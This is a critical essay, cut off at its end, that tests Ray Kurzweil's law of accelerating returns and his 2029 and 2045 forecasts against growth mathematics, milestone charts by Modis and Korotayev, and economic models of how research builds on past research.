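# Accelerating returns and the merging of biological and digital minds: the forecasts and the evidence

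## What the thesis says and where it came from

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that people use the products of each stage of technology to build the next, so progress gets faster. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He expects it to lead to what he calls the singularity, a period of change too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, and he expects humans to keep up by joining their minds to their machines. Kurzweil developed the first software that could read print in any typeface and has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for more than sixty years.

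Kurzweil (2001) set out the argument in a January essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He begins by criticizing most forecasters for taking what he calls the "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that change over the next ten or hundred years will continue at its recent pace. He thinks this mistake is natural because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He instead takes the "historical exponential view", in which the pace of change keeps rising, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

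Kurzweil starts with biology, arguing that evolution uses the results of each stage to produce the next. The first cells took billions of years to appear. DNA then gave life a way to record what worked, and later steps took less time. The major changes of the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Humans, who had both reason and thumbs, then began making tools, and technology advanced faster than biological evolution. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By 1000 AD a basic change of method took a century or two, and by 2001, by his reckoning, it took a few years. Kurzweil calls such a change a paradigm shift. He calls the overall speed of technical progress the paradigm-shift rate, and he says it doubles about every ten years.

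Kurzweil adds another feedback loop. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, which also raises the rate of exponential growth.

### Four claims in one

Kurzweil presents all this as a single law with a single consequence. It contains at least four claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

1. Technologies improve exponentially. A measure such as calculations per second per $1,000 grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time.
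2. The rate of improvement itself rises. The factor gets larger, so the time needed to double gets shorter.
3. This holds for technology as a whole, and not just for computing and its neighbours.
4. Humans will merge with the machines that result.

Exponential growth at a constant rate is enough to transform the world, but it is different from accelerating growth, in which the rate itself rises. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years for a century, it would increase about a quadrillionfold without its growth rate ever rising.

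If computing sped up while housing, farming and transport improved only slowly, the claim about technology as a whole would fail. Kurzweil writes that the law "applies to all of technology", but he also says that it can be measured precisely in "information based technologies". Most of his examples come from those technologies: computing speed, memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet. He also cites the shrinking size of machines, both mechanical and electronic, but his examples still cover a much narrower range than his claim.

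Kurzweil uses the merger to explain how progress could go on speeding up once humans can no longer think fast enough to keep up with it. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. For them, a year would be like a millennium. They would make themselves more intelligent still, and at a million times today's speed, an hour would yield a century of progress. Kurzweil assumes that these minds would grow out of ours, so that civilisation "will remain human". The arithmetic doesn't require this, because AI systems with no human past would do the research just as fast. Surgeons could also one day link brains to computers even if technology improved at an ordinary pace. The forecast of a merger therefore needs separate evidence about brains and devices, which charts of computing power can't provide.

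### Kinds of growth

In a later interview, BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil contrasted his view with conventional thinking by saying that economists expect 1, 2, 3, 4, when the real sequence is more like 1, 2, 4, 8. This example separates linear from exponential growth, but much of his thesis also depends on the difference between growth at a steady percentage rate and growth at a rising one, which the example leaves out. The table shows five quantities that all start at 1, where *t* is the number of periods that have passed.

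| Period | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 + t | 2^t | 2^(2^t − 1) | 6/(6 − t) | 20/(1 + 19/2^t) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 billion | 6 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 9.2 billion billion | no finite value | 15.4 |

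Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time is constant. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway across the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. At the end the total is about 18 million trillion. The story shows well how a steady process can seem to explode, but the doubling time stays at one square throughout.

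In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially. The table's version doubles once in the first period, twice in the second, four times in the third, and eight times in the fourth. Kurzweil claims this pattern for computing, though with a far gentler rise than in the table.

The hyperbolic column starts more slowly than any of the others and is still behind most of them at period 5, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 takes three periods, from 2 to 4 takes one and a half, and from 4 to 8 takes three quarters. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into six periods, and at the end of the sixth the formula has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. A double exponential has no singularity because its doubling times, though they also shrink, do so too slowly to add up to a finite total, so the quantity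 stays finite at every moment.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that growth rates "remain finite", so his singularity is not a mathematical one. Progress will only appear to become infinite, he says, from the limited viewpoint of present-day humans. An ordinary exponential curve has no special point at which it turns upward. Whether you draw it over ten periods or a hundred, the steep part always seems to be near the right-hand edge of the page. A date for the singularity therefore has to come from comparing the curve with something fixed, such as the capacity of a human brain.

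An S-curve begins like an exponential and ends on a plateau. The one in the table has a ceiling of 20, and for the first two periods an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell it from exponential growth. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, accepts that every technical approach follows this path, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off as it matures. He expects a new approach to take over each time, so that a chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential.

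People who study such trends usually plot them on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples. The step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 2 to 4, or from 500 to 1,000. Measured in doublings, the points in the exponential column sit at heights of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and form a straight line. The slope represents the percentage growth rate, so a straight line means that the rate has stayed constant. If the rate has risen, the line curves upward. The double exponential column does this, with heights of 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, and so does the hyperbolic column, which eventually becomes vertical. The S-curve flattens towards the horizontal.

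The word "accelerating" obscures the difference, because exponential growth does accelerate in the sense that the amount added in each period keeps rising, even when the growth rate is constant. Kurzweil gives the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected computers over two years in the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, and everyone noticed. The second increase was a thousand times larger, but the growth rate was the same, since the number of computers quadrupled in two years both times.

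In 2001 Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart. He reported, with some surprise, that the result curved upward instead of forming a straight line. Computing speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He described his chart differently in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), where he called the price-performance of computing "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" and said that the same shift had taken place every year for 81 years.

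The two descriptions cannot both be right. The 2024 chart starts later than the old one, in 1939, but this does not reconcile them, because both changes of pace that Kurzweil reported in 2001 came after that date, the first around 1950 and the second after 1966. If the line is straight, computing supports the claim that technologies improve exponentially but counts against the claim that the rate of improvement rises. Kurzweil cites the straight line as grounds for most of his predictions, so the change affects more than the wording.

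### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept advancing faster. This seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. The remark includes no mechanism and no mention of thinking machines.

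I. J. Good, a British mathematician, supplied a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His argument requires one sufficiently clever machine, and requires each improvement to make the next possible without too much extra difficulty. It does not depend on any long trend in the history of technology.

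The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined the word "singularity" with the mechanism, most influentially in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He expected entities of greater than human intelligence to drive progress ever faster, and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw the singularity as a limit on prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*).

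Kurzweil approached the subject through charts. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, back to older kinds of computing machines. Kurzweil broadened the pattern to technology in general and named it the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the idea famous, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) updated it. Kurzweil had already used Vinge's term in his 2001 essay and added the idea that humans would merge with the machines, though Kahn dates both to the 2005 book.

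These ideas fit together less well than their shared name suggests. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman AI. If Good is right, that arrival should break the trends by making progress jump, and if Vinge is right, nobody can say what happens afterwards. Kurzweil had given a partial answer in 2001, arguing that humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. That may justify describing the period in general terms, but putting dates on it is much harder.

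### The two dates

Kurzweil has nevertheless kept to two dates, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He made the first forecast in 1999. He told Science Friday that he meant a machine that could do anything a human can and could pass the Turing test by conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference on the forecast agreed it would happen, but on average expected it to take a hundred years. He first gave the 2045 date in his 2005 book.

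Kurzweil still held to both dates in 2026. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, attributed them to him early that year in a Metatrends newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. Diamandis is a friend and was selling a book, but he is well placed to know what Kurzweil predicts. In September, a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, also described Kurzweil as holding to both dates.

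The 2045 date has been more stable than the description of what should happen then. In 2001 the singularity meant change so fast that it would be a rupture in human history. In MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), it means having "fully merged with AI", with human intelligence expanded a millionfold. The two could happen decades apart, or one could happen without the other.

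Kahn reports that in 2026 Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the founders of the payments company Stripe and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark all said the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills". Clark used Vinge's definition, in which AI speeds up science until humans struggle to keep pace. By that definition, all of them could be right even if the merger Kurzweil forecasts was still nineteen years away.

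The merger also has a loose sense and a strict one. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil, who now advises the brain-interface company Subsense, argues that in putting language into machines people have already been "expanding who we are". If that counts as merging, it happened some time ago, and using a library might count too. The forecast for 2045 goes much further. Kurzweil told Science Friday that phones are a little slow, and that he wants a wireless link between the brain and remote computers so that thoughts appear without typing.

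## How the figure of 20,000 years is reached

Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years depends on the assumption that the rate of technical progress doubles every ten years, and on a choice about how to add up the decades. Each "year" is the amount of progress the world made in 2000. At a constant rate, the twenty-first century would contain 100 years of progress. If the rate doubles every decade, it is twice the 2000 rate in 2010, four times in 2020 and, after ten doublings, 1,024 times in 2100.

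The total comes to about 20,000 if you count each decade at the rate it reaches in its last year:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

This counts too much, because the rate reaches the higher value only at the decade's end. Counting each decade at its opening rate gives 10,230, which is too little. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is the area under the curve, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69:

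(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,760

Some of Kurzweil's other figures also fit the closing-rate method. In his 2001 essay, for example, he forecasts a century of progress in 25 calendar years. At closing rates, the first decade gives 20 years of progress, the second gives 40, and half of the third, at eight times the 2000 rate, gives another 40, for a total of 100. The smooth sum gives 67 years of progress over the same 25 years and takes almost 30 to reach 100.

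The Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005, gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 years and 20,000 in the next 100. If the rate of change doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, the totals are 10,220 and 20,460 years. However, the summary compares the change with that of the *last* 10,000 and 20,000 years. This is a far weaker claim, because Kurzweil reckons that the whole twentieth century amounted to only 20 or 25 years of change at the 2000 rate, and earlier centuries to much less.

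Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also writes that the twenty-first century will see roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Unlike the total, this ratio does not depend on how the decades are added up. Each year comes ten doublings after the same year a century earlier, so the ratio is always 1,024.

In the same passage, Kurzweil puts the twentieth century at about twenty years of progress, and expects another twenty in fourteen years and twenty more in the next seven. Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that this soon becomes absurd, because if the interval keeps halving, within about three decades the world will make a twentieth century's worth of progress about every eight hours. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the interval doesn't halve each time. The intervals are about 12.5 years, then 6.6, then 4.5, and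 later ones shrink too slowly to add up to a finite time. Bess's objection works against hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil's "fourteen, then seven" happens to resemble.

Half of the century's projected progress falls in the 2090s, and only about 2% comes before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Nearly all of the 20,000 years of progress therefore depends on enhanced or artificial minds.

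### How much hangs on the doubling time

The method of adding changes the answer by a factor of two at most. The doubling time matters far more. These totals all use the smooth sum:

| The rate of progress doubles every | Rate in 2100 (2000 = 1) | Years of progress in the century |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 5,793 | 66,800 |
| 10 years | 1,024 | 14,760 |
| 12 years | 323 | 5,570 |
| 15 years | 102 | 2,180 |
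| 20 years | 32 | 890 |
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 7 | 320 |
| never | 1 | 100 |

Lengthening the doubling time from ten years to twelve removes more than 60% of the progress. Progress accelerates in every row but the last, and even 320 years of progress in a century would be a great deal. Someone could therefore agree with Kurzweil that the pace is rising and still think his total is about fifty times too high.

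The figure of 20,000 years could also be too low, because it doesn't account for growth in the rate of acceleration itself. Kurzweil says in the 2001 essay that this rate is growing, which would make the doubling time shrink as the century goes on.

### Where the ten years come from

Because the 20,000-year figure is so sensitive, it needs a good measurement behind it. One of the charts Kurzweil relies on shows how long inventions took to reach a quarter of the US population. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said the telephone took half a century and the World Wide Web seven years, and he described the improvement as faster than exponential.

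The chart shows that people adopt new communication technologies sooner than they used to, but it doesn't support a ten-year doubling time. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and the Web appeared around 1990. Over those roughly 115 years, the adoption time fell to a seventh, so it halved almost three times, or about once every forty years. If it had halved every decade, it would have fallen from fifty years to about six days. A forty-year doubling time would produce about 270 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

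Kurzweil says only that the rate "currently" doubles every decade, so he could reply that the doubling time has shortened. But then the ten-year figure rests on the last few inventions in the chart, and he can't also apply it to the whole of the twentieth century, as he does when he counts it as twenty years of progress. The Web spread quickly because many people already had telephone lines and personal computers. That fits his idea that each technology helps to build the next, but the seven-year figure leaves out the time people spent building the network.

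### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a plot of major events in biological and technological history, from the first life through stone tools, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. For each event, he plots the time until the next event against how long ago the event happened, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

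Kurzweil plots fifteen lists of events compiled by other people to answer the objection that he chose events to suit the line. They include lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The compilers disagree about dates and what to include, which makes the line thicker, but it still slopes the same way. He concludes that the acceleration doesn't depend on his choice of events.

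Most of the lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, whose *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones. His appendix shows that most of the lists are of little use as evidence about modern technology. The *Britannica* list covers the history of life and ends with the arrival of modern humans 100,000 years ago, and the museum's list ends with Columbus. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second represents nearly 500 years. His last eleven entries are 400 or 500 years apart, as if he had chosen one for each second. Read literally, they show no acceleration over the past five millennia.

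Only one of the twelve outside lists, Sagan's, reached the twentieth century. Modis added a thirteenth of his own, partly to fill this gap. He says the other twelve influenced it to some extent, and he also assigned the exact dates in several of them. The lists are independent enough to show that many people see the same broad pattern, but the evidence for the decades needed to estimate a current doubling time is largely Modis's own judgement.

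That judgement doesn't support a ten-year doubling either. Modis puts 125 years between the steam engine and modern physics, another 50 before a cluster around 1950 (the structure of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy), and another 45 before the internet and the human genome. If the rate had doubled every decade and produced one milestone between 1900 and 1950, it would have produced about 22 between 1950 and 1995, but Modis lists one. He concludes that change came at a high but fairly constant rate throughout the twentieth century, and that the big acceleration of the scientific age came earlier, around the time of the steam engine.

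### Why the line comes out straight

People remember recent events in finer detail than old ones, and the fifteen lists can't correct for this because all the compilers lived at about the same time. The compilers also shared a human perspective. All eight milestones that Modis places between 28.5 million and 105,700 years ago concern apes or people, although other organisms, such as beetles and grasses, also evolved during that period. Modis accepts this limitation, writing that "the human point of view is all that counts".

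The way the chart is drawn explains much of the rest. Each event on a list is followed by one that falls between it and the present, so the wait between them can never be longer than the earlier event's age. If a list of 27 events starts ten billion years ago and ends five years ago, each event must be on average 2.3 times as old as the next. The typical wait is then a little over half of the earlier event's age. Some waits will be longer and some shorter, but a difference of a factor of two is hardly visible on a chart that spans nine powers of ten.

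You can get the same line from one person's memories. A woman of forty might list her grandmother's birth 90 years ago, her own 40 years ago, leaving home 18 years ago, her first child 8 years ago, a house move 3 years ago, a new job last year, an operation four months ago, a holiday six weeks ago and a quarrel last weekend. Plotted Kurzweil's way, these events would appear to accelerate smoothly towards a singularity today.

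Even so, technology has clearly changed faster in the past two centuries than it did when hand axes stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. A list of evenly spaced events would not produce the sloping line, but nobody writes such a list, because 27 events spread evenly over ten billion years would leave out all of human history. The straight line is therefore weak evidence for any particular law of acceleration.

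In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a blogger noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, and extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that such a line can't validly be extended. He wrote that an axis measuring "years ago" can't show the future, and that the chart is meant only to show that things sped up in the past. He pointed to the adoption times of communication technologies, plotted on an ordinary time axis, as a basis for forecasting.

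He is right that the line can't be extended into the future, where "years ago" has no meaning. But the blogger had extended it only through the three decades that had just passed, and found no weekly inventions there. The reply also leaves the adoption chart as the support for the ten-year doubling, though that chart shows an average of one halving about every forty years.

### Other curves through the same points

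Modis wanted to know what kind of growth the milestones follow, and for this he needed a measure of complexity. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important. It follows that

complexity added = a constant / time until the next milestone

so a milestone adds more complexity simply because another follows it sooner. By this rule modern physics, with 50 years until the next milestone, added twenty million times as much complexity as the first cells with nuclei, which had a billion years. Whatever this measures, it contains no information beyond the dates.

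Modis fitted two curves to the result. In one, the complexity added grows by a constant factor from each milestone to the next. He calls this exponential, but it is exponential in the number of milestones, not in time. Each wait between milestones is a bit less than half the previous one, so growth over time is hyperbolic. The waits would be 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, and all future change would be over by 2026. The other curve was logistic, or S-shaped. On this curve, the rate of change peaked around 1990, and the next milestones would come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

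Modis preferred the logistic curve, partly because the alternative seemed absurd and partly because the logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. That margin doesn't rule out either curve. The date of the peak is also uncertain. When he applied the method to a shorter list by another writer, Richard Coren, the peak came out at about 1860. Modis called this very good agreement, and it may be for a history of 15 billion years, but it would put the whole twentieth century after the peak.

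Taken at face value, the logistic curve gives almost the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast. Modis counts three milestones in the twentieth century, in 1900, 1950 and 1995, and his curve predicts two in the twenty-first. Kurzweil, who reproduces Modis's milestones in his book, expects a thousand times more progress this century than in the last.

About twenty years later, Modis noted in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the hyperbolic curve implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve now put the next one at about 2033. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as a milestone on a par with the internet, moved the peak to about the present and expected the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. If AI belongs on the list, it came well before the logistic curve's date of 2033. The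 hyperbolic curve has done worse, but the logistic curve survives partly because Modis can refit it whenever he judges that a new milestone has occurred.

The historian Andrey Korotayev went back to the same milestones and came down on the hyperbolic side. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each wait upside down, so that a wait of 50 years became a rate of one fiftieth of a milestone per year. He then looked for the formula that fitted best and found

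milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around 1 AD and one per century around 1829. It divides by zero in 2029, so Kurzweil's chart, which he calls exponential, contains a mathematical singularity that he overlooked. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list that shares no sources with Modis's and differs from it on many events. Korotayev fitted the same kind of formula to Panov's list and got a singularity in 2027. He adds that world population followed a similar curve until the early 1970s.

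Panov's list is good evidence against the suspicion that Modis arranged his dates. It does less to resolve the problem of memory, because Panov also looked back from about the year 2000 and chose a couple of dozen events to cover billions of years. Any such list will produce a close fit. The 2.054 mostly reflects how many events the compiler picked, and would roughly double if he had picked twice as many.

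The date of the singularity depends on only the few latest events, because an event a million years ago fits 2029 practically as well as 2100. The latest events give different dates. If you round the constant to 2 and date each rate from the earlier event, the wait after the steam engine gives a singularity in 2025, the wait after modern physics gives 2000, and the wait after 1950 gives 2040.

The formula also implies that between four and five milestones, each on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, occurred from 2000 to 2026, and that they now occur about once a year. Even if AI counts as one, the other three or four are hard to identify.

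Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion. He thinks 2029 more likely marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), he added that cosmic evolution slowed down during the universe's first few billion years, so acceleration isn't a general rule over the very long run. Kurzweil also rejects a literal infinity, and told the blogger that his trends are exponential or double exponential. His position is consistent, but if Korotayev has fitted the milestone series correctly, that series follows neither kind of trend.

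The total progress calculated for the 21st century depends on the curve used. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the total is 15,000 to 20,000 years of progress. On a hyperbolic curve, the total becomes infinite in 2029, while on a logistic curve, the 21st century sees less progress than the 20th.

### What a year of progress would be

Progress has no unit of measurement, so people who disagree about how much has occurred can't settle the matter by measuring, as they could with a distance. Modis sees the same difficulty with complexity, which he says has neither a satisfactory definition nor a practical measure. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who asked whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac. Counting paradigm shifts doesn't help unless someone can say how big a change has to be to qualify, and whether the Web counts for as much as agriculture.

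This makes a forecast hard to check even after its date has arrived. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the entire twentieth century. Those 25 years are now about up. The twentieth century brought antibiotics, aircraft, nuclear power and the computer, and electricity to most homes. There is no agreed way to weigh these against the more recent advances Kurzweil could point to, such as AI and the fall in the cost of reading DNA, though his claim will sound plainly false to many people.

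Even when progress can be measured, the total depends on the unit. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year for a century. If a year of progress means one doubling, the century holds 100 years of progress. If it means the first year's gain in calculations per second per dollar, each year brings twice as much progress as the one before, and the same century holds about 10^30 years of progress.

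## The feedback model and the chain of S-curves

Historical charts can't show how quickly progress will speed up, so the forecasts depend heavily on why it should. Kurzweil offers two mechanisms. One is a feedback loop, which he expressed as a set of equations, and the other is the chain of S-curves.

### Kurzweil's equations

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil models computing with two quantities. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Together these give

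dW/dt = k·W

where dW/dt is the knowledge gained per year and k is a constant. The solution is

W = W₀·e^(kt)

where W₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. This is ordinary exponential growth. A feedback loop of this strength keeps growth going but doesn't make the growth rate rise.

To make it rise, Kurzweil adds money. Spending on computing, N, grows exponentially at its own rate g, and people gain knowledge in proportion to the total amount of computation, which is N times V:

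dW/dt = k·N(t)·W, where N(t) = N₀·e^(gt)

At any moment W grows at the rate k·N(t), so its growth rate rises in step with spending. The solution, in which exp[x] means e^x, is

W = W₀·exp[(k·N₀/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. If spending doubles every ten years, so does the growth rate.

The 2001 essay contains a different solution. Leaving out a constant in front, it is

V = (C^(at))^(bt)

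Kurzweil calls this a double exponential too, but raising a power to a power only multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals C^(ab·t²), an exponential of time squared. Its growth rate rises linearly, so it doubles between years 10 and 20 but takes until year 40 to double again and until year 80 to double a third time. Kurzweil gave the right solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Sandberg (2009) still repeats the older form as a "double exponential" in a review of such models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

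Correcting the algebra brings out a bigger problem. In both the essay and the appendix, Kurzweil gives a formula that he fitted to twentieth-century computers:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential whose growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. In Kurzweil's model the growth rate rises in proportion to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. The appendix puts spending at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply roughly $300 billion in 1900 at the same prices. But computing in 1900 meant little more than mechanical tabulators for the US census. Spending must therefore have risen far more than 3.4-fold, and the extra money produced much less acceleration than the equations imply.

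A steady exponential trend doesn't even prove that computers are helping to improve computers. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge *multiplies* computing power, just as a better wiring method and a better processor design each speed up the same chip. Under this assumption, a constant number of people adding knowledge at a constant pace would produce Moore's law without feedback. If computers did the work instead, adding knowledge in proportion to their speed, computing power would become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil agrees that innovations multiply one another, and for this reason calls his own assumption conservative.

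### How much technology helps to make technology

Growth economists use a more general equation, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, applies to the whole stock of ideas:

dA/dt = δ·R·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects research productivity. If φ is above zero, past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect. If it is below zero, past discoveries make new ones harder, just as fishing a pond makes the remaining fish harder to catch. Kurzweil's model is the case where φ equals 1 and spending replaces R.

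His main argument, that each stage of technology supplies better tools for the next, is a reason to think φ is above zero, but it doesn't show that φ is as high as 1. If φ is 0.5, each researcher adds 41% more new technology per year when technology doubles, but would have to add 100% more to keep the growth rate constant. Growth therefore slows, even though researchers have better tools every year.

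The table shows how much φ matters. A and R both start at 1 and δ is 0.02, so technology initially grows at 2% a year in every row.

| φ | Level of technology after 40 years, if research effort stays fixed | Growth rate after 100 years, if research effort rises 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.50 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 3.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.19 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.23 | 15% |
| 2 | 5.00 (infinite in year 50) | infinite in year 35 |

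When φ is below 1, technology (A) can keep growing at a steady rate g only if research effort (R) grows at (1 − φ)·g. If φ is 0.5, research effort has to grow 1% a year for technology to grow 2% a year. If φ is −2, it has to grow 6% a year, which means doubling about every twelve years.

When research effort grows at rate n, the path of technology depends on φ. If φ is below 1, technology's growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ). If φ is exactly 1, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, as Kurzweil says. If φ is above 1, technology becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore requires φ to be exactly 1, a value for which Jones finds "little in the way of intuition or evidence".

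This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kurzweil only needs φ to be close to 1 to be roughly right about this century. As Jones says, an economy with φ at 0.95 would behave much like one with φ at 1. In the table, its growth rate is 11% after a century instead of 15%, and would eventually level off at 40%. But the estimates of φ are lower. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) found that models with φ at 1 conflict with the record of the industrialized economies, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts φ at about −2 for the US economy and about 0.8 for Moore's law.

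### Money that follows success

In Kurzweil's equations, spending (N) grows at a steady rate whatever happens to technology. Sandberg questions this assumption. If better computers make the world richer, and people put some of the extra wealth back into computing, then N depends on W. Adding any such dependence to the equations sends W to infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil himself says people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. With φ at 1, this description implies hyperbolic growth, while his equations give a double exponential.

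The same loop could rescue acceleration if φ is below 1. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to A^ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly effort responds to technology. The general equation then becomes

dA/dt = δ·A^(φ + ε)

and growth speeds up if φ and ε add up to more than 1. With φ at 0.5, effort would have to rise faster than the square root of technology. With φ at −2, it would have to rise faster than the cube. Sandberg describes a similar result for an economy that invests part of its capital in research, where capital and past ideas can produce explosive growth together even if neither could alone. For most of history the number of capable people has limited R, but AI systems that do research could loosen that limit.

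Kurzweil considers exponents above 1 in his appendix but rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. He suggests a feedback loop slightly stronger than the plain exponential, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W + W·ln W. He bases the logarithm on networks, arguing that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users.

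The result is a double exponential that never reaches infinity, but a small change to the equation would make it do so. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that squaring the logarithm is enough. Raising it to any exponent above 1 is also enough. At the table's starting rate and with fixed effort, an exponent of 1.1 gives infinity in year 500, and 1.01 in year 5,000. It's hard to see why the value people get from a network should determine how fast they make discoveries, let alone this precisely.

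The impossibility of infinite knowledge doesn't settle the value of φ either. Sandberg points out that theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take these as a sign of where a theory stops applying. Newton's law gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, yet it still describes the planets' motion very well. Technology could likewise follow a hyperbolic curve for decades, then depart from it before the critical date.

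### From one method to the next

The equations so far represent technology as a single smooth quantity. In practice, engineers improve one method until it stops yielding worthwhile gains, then switch to another.

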